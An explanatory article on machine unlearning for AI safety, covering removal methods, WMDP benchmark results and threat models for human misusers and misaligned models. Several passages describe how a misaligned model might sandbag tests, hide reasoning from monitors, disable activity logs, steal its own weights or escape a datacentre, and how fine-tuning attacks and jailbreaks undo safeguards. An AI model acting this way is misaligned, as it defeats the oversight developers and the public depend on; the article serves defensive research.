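# Testing Unlearned AI Models Against Human Misusers and Against the Model Itself

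## What it means to remove knowledge from an AI model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to a privacy rule, the European Union's "right to be forgotten", under which a person can ask a company to delete their data. A search engine can easily drop a link from its index, but separating one person's data from everything else in a neural network turned out to be hard.

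The same techniques have since been used for safety. A general-purpose language model learns a good deal of virology and computer security from its training text, and some of that could help a person make a weapon or attack a power grid. The target knowledge is the facts or skills that a developer wants the model to lack. A developer can try to remove this knowledge from a finished model or try to avoid teaching it in the first place.

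### How a model comes to know things

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make up the model. During training, a program gives the model a passage and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change for each weight if that weight alone changed slightly, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

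Pretraining trains a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of what it knows. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a chosen, usually small, set of data, and takes far less computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, took over 184,000 hours of processor time. Fine-tuning it to change how it wrote about Harry Potter took about one hour.

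A model also has a context, which is the text available to it while it works, such as instructions, documents, search results and its own notes. It can use a new fact from its context without changing its weights. Removing a fact from the weights therefore does not stop the model from using it if somebody later puts it into the context.

What people can do with a model also depends on who holds its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain the model. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send text and get text back. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights.

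### Ways of withholding knowledge

A company that hosts a model can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers without changing the model itself. The other methods change what the model learns or how it uses what it has learned.

Refusal training is the most familiar method. A developer collects requests for dangerous help, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. In a related method, people pick the answer they prefer from several, and further training rewards the model for answers of that kind. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these methods mostly teach the model when to withhold a capability and leave the capability in place. Users have long got around refusals by rewording their requests, for instance by presenting a harmful request as teaching material. The training also makes the model refuse some harmless questions.

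Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a model that already has it. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs the ordinary training step on the unwanted text with the sign reversed, so that each weight moves in the direction that raises the loss. Eldan and Russinovich found that this worked poorly on the Harry Potter books. They explain that if a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" doesn't make it forget the plot, but does damage its grasp of the words "my name is". When a sentence does depend on the books, as with "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less likely just leaves "Hermione" as the most likely answer.

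Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took another route with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network as it reads. During fine-tuning the model reads hazardous text (biology papers, or passages about hacking) alternately with ordinary text from Wikipedia. On the hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large. On the ordinary text, it holds them close to what the original model produced. The quantity to minimise, averaged over tokens, is

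L = ‖M_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α·‖M_new(ordinary) − M_old(ordinary)‖²

where M stands for the activations at the chosen layer, u is a random vector of length one, c sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. Later layers then struggle to process the oversized signal. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject, until Li and colleagues worked out that the size of the activations was doing the work and the direction hardly mattered.

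Data filtering removes harmful documents from the training data before the model learns from them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. The classifier is the weak point of this method. Their most accurate one needed too much compute to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. Classifiers that need little compute also discard a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite a hazardous-biology filter that caught 98% of what it should, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to pretrain again.

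Gradient routing lets the model learn the target knowledge but confines it to a part of the network that the developer later deletes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it on children's stories, aiming to remove what the model learned from any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. They added spare neurons to a small model and trained it from scratch. For selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or blocked learning in the original neurons of certain layers, so that the spare neurons learned from those words instead. Then they deleted the spare neurons and briefly retrained the model on ordinary stories to repair the damage.

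Labels are never complete, so a developer can't filter out every forest story. Routing can help with the ones that filtering misses. Once the spare neurons predict forest words well, an unlabelled forest story leaves the rest of the network little to learn, and its content tends to end up in the spare neurons too, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In their tests, filtering held up best against retraining when every story was labelled. Routing did better when some labels were missing, but it made the model worse at ordinary stories. Shilov and colleagues later refined the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed general learning by about 6%. The evidence comes from small models, since theirs had 254 million weights and the largest language model in the earlier paper had 700 million.

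### Suppression and removal

Knowledge can be removed from a model's weights, or it can be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not show in the model's answers. The two cases can look identical from the outside. Harry Potter is a good example for explaining why, since nobody is in danger if the knowledge leaks.

Eldan and Russinovich gave up on gradient ascent and instead tried to estimate what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict at each point in the text. They listed about 1,500 terms peculiar to the books, gave each a generic substitute ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), and ran the original model on the substituted text. They then weakened any predictions that were still specific to the books, and fine-tuned the model to give the adjusted predictions when it read the real text. This seemed to work, since the model had originally named Harry's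 two best friends as Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger but afterwards said they were "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then tested the same model in other ways. On the original measure, which graded how much Harry Potter material appeared in the model's completions, it scored 77% lower than Llama-2. On trivia questions, most of that gap disappeared, and on short-answer questions the model did slightly better than Llama-2. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on Llama-2, so much of the knowledge was still there. The original measure probably overstated the forgetting because it rewarded completions without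 Harry Potter vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid.

Other evidence on this example is less consistent. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of questions in Russian that get the altered model to recall basic facts about Harry Potter, but Lynch and colleagues found that the altered model still did worse than the original in both Russian and Spanish. A model can also appear ignorant without any change to its weights. Liu points out that a capable model can pretend to have forgotten if a user asks it to. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Llama-2 is given a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device and gives a reply in which it "blinks innocently", denies having heard of such a thing, and winks. The paper counts this reply as correct unlearning.

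Saying that knowledge has been removed from a model is a stronger claim than saying that the model does badly at a task, and it is harder to establish. Cloud and colleagues reserve the term "robust unlearning" for models that lack the internal mechanisms for the task. Data filtering is the method most likely to meet this standard, because a model cannot retain a document it was never trained on. But a filter can miss relevant documents, and a model may still piece together some of the excluded material from harmless sources.

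### How researchers score forgetting

The usual benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms a component of it. They deliberately leave out weapon recipes, because publishing those would do the harm the benchmark is meant to prevent.

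Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the topics of the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones, but both sets are multiple-choice, so the comparison doesn't test whether that format is a fair measure of what a model knows.

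Each question has four options. The tester gives the model the question and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable as its answer, so blind guessing scores 25%. Successful unlearning should bring WMDP accuracy down to about that level while scores on general tests hold. The usual general tests are MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation. Li and colleagues reported these results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, after RMU and after LLMU, an older method that relies on gradient ascent:

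| Test | Original model | After LLMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (%) | 63.7 | 59.5 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (%) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects (%) | 58.1 | 44.7 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, virology only (%) | 52.4 | 37.4 | 25.9 |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.33 | 1.00 | 7.10 |

LLMU ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation but barely reduced its knowledge of biology. RMU did what its designers wanted, except that the model's score on introductory virology, which many students and nurses need, fell to the level of guessing. The overall MMLU score doesn't show this loss.

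Because guessing earns 25%, raw percentages can understate how much knowledge a method removes. Chen and colleagues therefore count only accuracy above chance. Their filter lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, so losing 2.9 points is a reduction of 33%. The same calculation for RMU on Zephyr's biology score gives 84%.

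Test scores don't show that RMU removes more knowledge than filtering does, because the models differ and, more importantly, a low score means something different in each case. When a model has had no special treatment, failing a virology test is decent evidence that it doesn't know virology. RMU trains a model to produce scrambled activations whenever virology comes up, so a low score afterwards is mainly evidence that the scrambling works. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which alters only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and further training on hacking material restored the model's cybersecurity score.

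The WMDP score also doesn't measure what a model can do with help, because the model answers four-option questions without a textbook, a search engine or training on new material. Choosing the right option doesn't show that a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work either, and Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not by itself make a model dangerous. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) accept simple scores for tracking research progress but consider them unsuitable when safety depends on the unlearning, where they argue that testers have to try to recover the knowledge.

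Two adversaries might try to recover the target knowledge after it has been removed. One is a human misuser, who wants to get it from the model to do harm. The other is the model itself, if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would use the knowledge for them.

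## Stating who the adversary is and what it can do

Before security engineers test a defence, they write a threat model, which describes whom they are defending against. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household safe in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can see from this that the rating doesn't cover, for example, a burglar with more time.

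The claim that a model "has unlearned bioweapons knowledge" leaves out who the adversary is and what it can do. The claim may be true for a student who types questions into a website but false for a programmer who has downloaded the weights. Even if it is true for both, an assessor may learn little from it about a model that can look things up for itself.

### Five questions about an adversary

An assessor can describe an adversary by stating what access it has, what outside material it brings, how much skill and compute it has, how long it can work, and what counts as success.

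Access determines which attacks are possible. A person with text-only access can send questions and documents and read the answers. The company that hosts the model sees these exchanges and can filter them. It can also run classifiers on the model's internal activations, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out. Hosted fine-tuning gives the person more influence over the model because they choose the training examples. Someone with weight access can fine-tune the model, delete parts of it or read its activations in private. The developer can't take the weights back, since every downloaded copy keeps working.

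Outside material is whatever the adversary has that the model lacks. A person might paste a journal article into the context, or fine-tune the model on thousands of articles. The material used affects what a successful attack means. If fine-tuning on cookery recipes restores a model's knowledge of virology, that knowledge was still in the weights, whereas a model fine-tuned on virology textbooks may have learned the subject again. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give their attacker some of the facts that a developer tried to remove. They then check whether the attacker can recover other facts that nobody could guess from the ones supplied.

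A human misuser needs skill in machine learning to fine-tune a model, and skill in the subject to use its answers. Developers often have a beginner in mind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with "basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain or produce biological and similar weapons.

The description of the adversary can include its compute as a number. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is a heavy attack compared with the few hundred steps that were enough to undo earlier safeguards, but it is small compared with pretraining the models, which took 550 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. A safeguard can be worth having even if it fails against an adversary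 with unlimited resources. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that removal may fail against an adversary with the weights, the training data and no limit on spending, but they argue that raising the cost reduces the threat from most realistic adversaries.

Time matters because a person who has downloaded the weights can repeat a failed attack with slightly different settings until it works. Qi and colleagues broke two published defences partly in this way. A model may also get further over weeks of work than it does in a short test. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers mostly measure a model straight after unlearning, which gives little insight into whether it could gradually rebuild a capability as it continues to operate.

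Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model starts complying with harmful requests, and others if its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark rises. An assessor also has to decide which users to test against. Qi and colleagues distinguish the average-case question of whether an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident from the worst-case question of whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. They note that most stakeholders care more about the worst case, because a single determined misuser could do critical harm.

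### Four adversaries compared

The table answers the five questions for two kinds of human misuser and for a misaligned model in two situations.

| Question | Person with the weights | Person using a hosted model | Model working only in its context | Model with tools and long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full weights, with no filters or logs | Text, and sometimes fine-tuning that the company runs | Produces text but cannot change its weights | Produces text and operates tools, but normally cannot change its weights |
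| Outside material | Any documents, data or other models the person can collect | Documents pasted into the context, or examples sent in for fine-tuning | Only what somebody has put into the context | Whatever it can find by searching, plus the results of its own experiments |
| Skill and compute | Beginner to expert; whatever hardware the person can buy or rent | Beginner to expert; whatever the account allows | Its remaining knowledge and its reasoning; the compute for one conversation | Its remaining knowledge and its reasoning; the compute for the whole task, including any programs it runs |
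| Time | No limit | Until the company notices and closes the account | One conversation | As long as the task runs, with notes that carry results forward |
| Success | Useful help that other sources do not offer | Useful help that other sources do not offer, in spite of the company's filters | Works out the target knowledge and uses it unnoticed | Finds or works out the target knowledge and acts on it unnoticed |

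An assessor then fills in the details for a particular model. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a small model. The adversary might be a biology graduate who has little programming experience, one rented server, a few thousand published papers and three months. The adversary succeeds if the model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure that a search engine and other public models could not.

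Suppose a company is about to let a model maintain its computer systems. The adversary might be the model itself, working on tasks that last several days, with access to the company's files and the web but not to its own weights. It succeeds if it finds out how to switch off the activity logs without a reviewer noticing.

These descriptions narrow the choice of tests. For the graduate, the assessor would fine-tune the model on papers and then ask it about laboratory procedures. For the maintenance model, the assessor would set long tasks with search turned on and would have no reason to fine-tune on papers.

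### How the person and the model differ

A person can bring data and change the weights but may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose an unlearned model still answers virology questions fluently but gets half of them wrong. A virologist would spot the errors, while a beginner might spend months following one, so wrong answers offer some protection against beginners and much less against experts. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, considers exploiting this by deliberately teaching a model false facts, but notes that people might get around it by sampling many answers and checking them against an outside source.

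A misaligned model usually can't change its weights and has to start from the knowledge left in them, which may be a lot. Barez and colleagues describe a model that no longer knows certain security exploits but reconstructs them by combining basic programming concepts. With tools, the model can also search for missing information, run experiments and save the results in its notes. Experiments are more useful in some fields than in others. A model can run a program and read the error messages, but it can't do a biology experiment without a laboratory or a person to work in one.

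Both adversaries can exploit some of the same weaknesses. Roger imagines a developer who replaces every Harry Potter fact in a model with its opposite. An attacker, whether a human misuser or a misaligned model, could notice the pattern and recover the facts by reversing the answers.

The value of the removed knowledge also depends on who wants it. A human misuser gains from a model only what other sources don't already offer, so removing a fact that is in every textbook hinders that person very little. Those sources include other models. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a patient misuser may be able to wait for a published model that has the missing knowledge. A test of misuse therefore needs to compare people who have the unlearned model with people who have every other source but not that model.

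A misaligned model can recover removed knowledge only from sources it can reach. Without a web connection it can't open a textbook, so removing even common knowledge may set it back. Connecting it to the web undoes much of the benefit of removing that knowledge.

The model also has to avoid detection, which is hardly a concern for a person running downloaded weights at home. Most ways of acquiring knowledge leave traces. Searches appear in logs, experiments use compute, and a reviewer can read saved notes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitoring program can read it. Siddiqui and colleagues call such monitoring fragile because a model might conceal its real reasoning, though they cite arguments that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve a hard problem. Even imperfect monitoring is more likely to catch a model that looks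 something up than one that silently recalls it, which is part of Roger's case for removing knowledge from models that might be misaligned.

A misaligned model may also perform badly in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An ordinary quiz can't distinguish a model that is sandbagging from one that doesn't know the answers. In a test for human misuse, where an assessor plays the misuser, the main worry is instead that the assessor's attack is weaker than a real one.

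Roger argues that fine-tuning is a more reliable check. Training the model to answer correctly on some of the removed facts should make it try, and if the other facts are still in its weights, its accuracy on those should rise too. The assessor uses weight access for this test even though the adversary has none. A written threat model should state the assessor's access separately from the adversary's. Otherwise, a reader may infer from a fine-tuning test that the developer was worried only about people who fine-tune.

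### Threat models in unlearning research

Early unlearning research was about privacy, so it considered neither of these adversaries. A 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, for instance, asked entrants to make an age-prediction model forget certain photographs of faces. The attacker in privacy research typically tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct the record from the model (model inversion).

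Security researchers have also studied people who abuse unlearning itself. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the adversary submits deletion requests through the normal channel. The developer carries them out and, in doing so, damages the model's knowledge of a sensitive subject that none of the requests mentioned. A paper can therefore have a careful threat model for unlearning without covering weapons or misaligned models.

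The safety argument for removing capabilities emerged around 2023 and covered both human misusers and the model itself from the start. By then, researchers had repeatedly broken the refusal training of leading models with jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) and small amounts of fine-tuning. Supporters of removal also argued that developers can't anticipate every failure before release, including deception by the model, and that a model without dangerous capabilities would do less damage when something went wrong.

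Their proposed tests were mostly about human misusers, though, and their running example was a would-be bioterrorist. They wanted an unlearned model to withstand questions in less common languages, jailbreaks, fine-tuning and attempts to read the knowledge out of its activations. They even wanted it to be of little help in an open-book test, where someone shows it the relevant papers.

Later work often had a narrower threat model. Li and colleagues developed RMU with hosted models in mind. In a passage that the notes *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering* reproduce, they exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, because a company that hosts a model can always apply unlearning last, just before customers use it. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but RMU's low WMDP scores therefore give no assurance about a model whose weights are public.

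Two defences from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, were designed for models with public weights. Both work much as RMU does, but try to make the effect survive fine-tuning. RepNoise's designers assume an attacker who changes the weights only by fine-tuning. TAR's designers claim it resists fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and report testing it against 28 "adversaries". Qi and colleagues examined these defences because both have a clear threat model and explicit conditions for failure, so their claims can be checked.

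They still found that the stated limits didn't match the tests. RepNoise's designers tried only a moderate range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and didn't include that limit in the threat model. In TAR's tests on biological weapons, 20 of the 28 adversaries used the same kind of attack on the same dataset with different settings, and the main result was an average over all 28. An attacker can pick whichever settings work best, so a developer can judge the danger better from the worst result than from the average.

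Qi and colleagues say that a developer who claims a safeguard is durable in general has to test it against the whole range of changes an adversary could make to the weights. Otherwise, the developer should limit the claim to a defined threat model, say which tools the attacker may use, and search thoroughly for attacks within those limits. They think limited claims can be valuable. For example, a safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning by ordinary customers is still progress if the developer states that limit.

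This is good advice, but an attacker may have much longer with a model than with a safe. Fifteen minutes is a sensible limit for a burglary because somebody may come home. Nobody interrupts a person with downloaded weights, so for that adversary a limit on effort is more informative than a limit on time. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measure effort by how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs for fine-tuning before a model without medical training predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. For a model with a billion weights, their method raises that amount more than twentyfold compared with filtering alone. The developer still needs a separate argument that real misusers would give up at that point.

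In all these threat models, from RMU's to the one in *DETER*, the adversary is a person. Misaligned models appear more often as a reason for unlearning than as an adversary in the tests. Barez and colleagues, for example, are concerned about situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about its own developers, training and deployment. A misaligned model could use this knowledge to exploit the biases of the people who rate its answers, or to plant security holes in users' code so that it can copy itself elsewhere. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could remove some of this knowledge, both to reveal how the model behaves without it and to prevent harm. They also want testers to examine whether a model can rebuild removed capabilities from what it still knows.

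Their summary table of evaluation criteria is much closer to the older research. It covers whether unlearning carries over to rephrased material, whether other abilities survive, how much computation the method takes, whether it resists membership inference and inversion attacks, and whether the knowledge is hard to restore by relearning. They discuss relearning through fine-tuning. No criterion covers a model that recovers the knowledge by reasoning or fails the tests on purpose.

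*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) also gives both motives. Its introduction mentions hacking and bioweapons knowledge, and then the possibility that models learn about, and later subvert, the safeguards that control them. O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues focus on the misaligned model, and pretrained models on data filtered to remove information about subverting safeguards.

Some results about human misusers also apply to misaligned models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information once it was in the context, for instance after a search tool retrieved it. Either a person or a model that runs its own searches could put it there. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with their version of gradient routing to have the same weakness. Resistance to fine-tuning applies less directly. A model that can't change its weights can't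 attack by fine-tuning, so for this adversary, this resistance matters only as evidence that the weights don't contain the knowledge.

### Thieves, insiders and people with agents

Real adversaries don't always fit one column of the table. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on tampering with training data, lists a foreign power with advanced hacking capabilities, an employee of an AI company and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers. All three could also try to recover knowledge that a developer has removed from a model.

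A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model has, in effect, an open-weight model. The company can't filter or log the thief's use of it, or stop that use by closing an account. Li and colleagues' reason for excluding fine-tuning doesn't apply here either, because the company no longer controls what happens to the model after unlearning. A company that takes theft seriously should test its hosted model against a person who has the weights. It should probably assume that this person has considerable skill and compute, given what it takes to steal the weights. A misaligned model could also steal its own weights by copying them to a machine outside the company's control. It would then have the access that the table lists for a person, and the danger would depend partly on whether it could train models.

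An insider may not need to attack the unlearned model if they can open a version that still has the sensitive knowledge. Shilov and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that a developer can keep one version with that knowledge and one without it, and deploy each according to how far it trusts the users. A company that unlearns a finished model and keeps the original also has a complete version that an insider could open. Roger mentions insiders as a possible source of misuse when a company deploys models internally, and considers refusals and monitoring far from foolproof for judging a user's intentions. Against an insider, restricting who can open the original weights probably matters more than improving the unlearning.

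A person who directs a capable agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools, combines the strengths of both adversaries. The person can supply papers and money and do the laboratory work. The agent can find sources, compare answers and keep working for days, which helps a beginner judge what to believe. The agent doesn't have to be misaligned, because it may just be following instructions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested something close to this with staged attacks, which combine fine-tuning with relevant text retrieved into the context. None of the defences they tried withstood the combination.

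For a pair like this, the assessor can fill in the table again and use the stronger party's answer to each question, as long as the two can share what they have. A beginner who rents a hosted agent gains its persistence and search skill but has to work within the hosting company's filters. If the beginner has the agent's weights, those filters no longer apply, and the agent may be able to help with the fine-tuning.

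## Choosing which knowledge to remove for each adversary

A person trying to make a biological weapon needs to know how to do certain laboratory work, while a misaligned model trying to escape control needs knowledge of how its developers train, test and monitor it. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology and report an excellent WMDP score without removing any of its knowledge of how companies catch models that misbehave.

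A wrong choice of target knowledge is expensive to correct, especially with data filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as an effective way to limit knowledge of cyber and biological attacks, but says that experiments with it are costly, error-prone and slow. Roger says that a developer needs to get the filter right on the first try, because experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide to a large one.

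### Biology and chemistry for the human misuser

Most work on human misuse targets weapons knowledge, especially in biology. Chen and colleagues filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed only material on biological threats. The main reason for this focus is the scale of the possible harm. AI companies and governments have both named biological risk among the most important risks to study.

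Biology is also easier to separate from ordinary use than some other dangerous subjects. Roger gives the example of a developer who wants a model to help students in hacking competitions but not criminals. Removing information can't achieve this, because both groups need the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a similar difficulty with all dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, because developers care more about what users can get from a model than about what the model itself knows. The paper still describes filtering as the safer option while other safeguards are weak. It also suggests, as Shilov and colleagues do, keeping a complete version of the model for trusted users.

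The same knowledge can also be a target for removal in models other than chatbots. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, studied specialised models that learn mainly from biological data instead of general text. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, though the effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. A misuser may have both kinds of model, so removing virology from a chatbot addresses only one of them.

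### What limits a novice in the laboratory

Choosing biology as the target assumes that a novice lacks knowledge that a model could supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their five tasks together resembled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

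One study randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

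So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range is wide, from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps that staff recorded, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

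The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for this task. On DNA assembly, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, better than text does. But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had expected it to make growing cells hard, and more than half of the people without models succeeded.

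The trial gives developers a rough upper limit on what removal could achieve, because removing knowledge from a model can't take away more help than the complete model gave. For these novices, that help was probably modest. Both groups could read textbooks online, so textbook facts were probably among the least valuable help the models provided. Specific practical help, such as choosing materials and correcting mistakes, may be better to remove.

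The result also weakens the case for using benchmark scores to measure danger. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly because they scored well on biology benchmarks, but those scores didn't translate into much success in the lab. A large fall in such a score after unlearning could therefore correspond to a small fall in real risk.

That ceiling applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocols. An expert may also gain more than a novice from the same model. However, a real misuser would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

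### What a misaligned model would need to know

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge listed what a model would have to know to behave well throughout training while keeping aims of its own. It would need to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, and probably something about its own architecture. It would also need to understand how its later use will differ from training, and what its human overseers look for and encourage.

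Deceiving testers takes further knowledge. The model would have to know that people will probably shut it down if they discover its aims, and be able to tell a test from real use. If the testers read its activations, it would also need a rough idea of how their methods work.

Much of this is available on the web. Millidge argued that a model could not work it out from a small amount of unrelated data, so leaving the relevant documents out of training would be an easy precaution. The bluntest version of his proposal excludes the main online forums for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and all the machine-learning papers on a large preprint server. He guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. Some writers already mark their documents with a "canary string" so that developers can find them and leave them out of training.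 Millidge thought this relied too much on individual authors.

His proposal would affect a lot of harmless technical material, and it doesn't distinguish knowledge a model could easily replace from knowledge it couldn't. Roger's 2024 essay does, sorting the candidates for removal by whether a model could rediscover them. It also exempts some models that need the knowledge for their work.

| Knowledge | Could a model rediscover it from scratch? | Models that Roger would let keep it |
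|---|---|---|
| Biology, especially virology | Very hard | None listed |
| Facts about its situation, such as who runs the company and the politics around it | Very hard | None listed |
| What a misaligned model could do to gain power, and why it might fake good behaviour | Probably, with enough time to think | Models that work on preventing this |
| Known types of software vulnerability | Probably, with enough time to think | Models that work on cybersecurity |
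| Known persuasion strategies | Probably, with enough time to think | Models that work on defences against persuasion |
| Known jailbreaks | Probably, with enough time to think | Models that work on making monitors resist jailbreaks |

A model can't easily recover facts about viruses or about a company by thinking harder, because those facts come from experiments and events. Roger expects removing them to reduce the risk of an AI takeover even if models become very good at reasoning that people can't read. The other knowledge in the table is mostly ideas and techniques. A model could probably reinvent the idea of faking good behaviour, but it would have to think about it at some length, and even basic monitoring of its written reasoning may catch it doing so. Removing these ideas therefore helps a company much more if it monitors its models.

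Roger gives the example of a model that tries to hack its way out of a datacentre. Suppose 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows about are fake and it can't tell which. Trying a fake one would probably get it caught. A model planning a takeover would have similar trouble if it had never read about how a takeover might work, didn't know which countermeasures people had developed, and couldn't tell which of its thoughts people could read.

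Roger also says that removal can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, as with the hacking students, or from using information that it rediscovers or finds in its context. More capable models will rediscover more, so he doesn't expect this approach to restrain a radically superintelligent one. He hopes it will help during a period when models are already dangerous and very useful but can't yet easily replace the knowledge developers have removed.

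Virology is on the list for both adversaries, but for different reasons. A human misuser might want help with a procedure, while Roger worries that a misaligned model could threaten people with a biological weapon. A low WMDP biology score is therefore some evidence about both adversaries, if the knowledge is really gone. WMDP's cybersecurity questions are also relevant to software vulnerabilities, but the benchmark has no questions about who runs an AI company or how the company monitors its models.

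### Filtering out facts about training and oversight

O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested whether filtering pretraining data can remove the knowledge that a misaligned model would use against its overseers. They pretrained language models with and without information relevant to subversion, including strategies for subverting safeguards and details of the defences against those strategies. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

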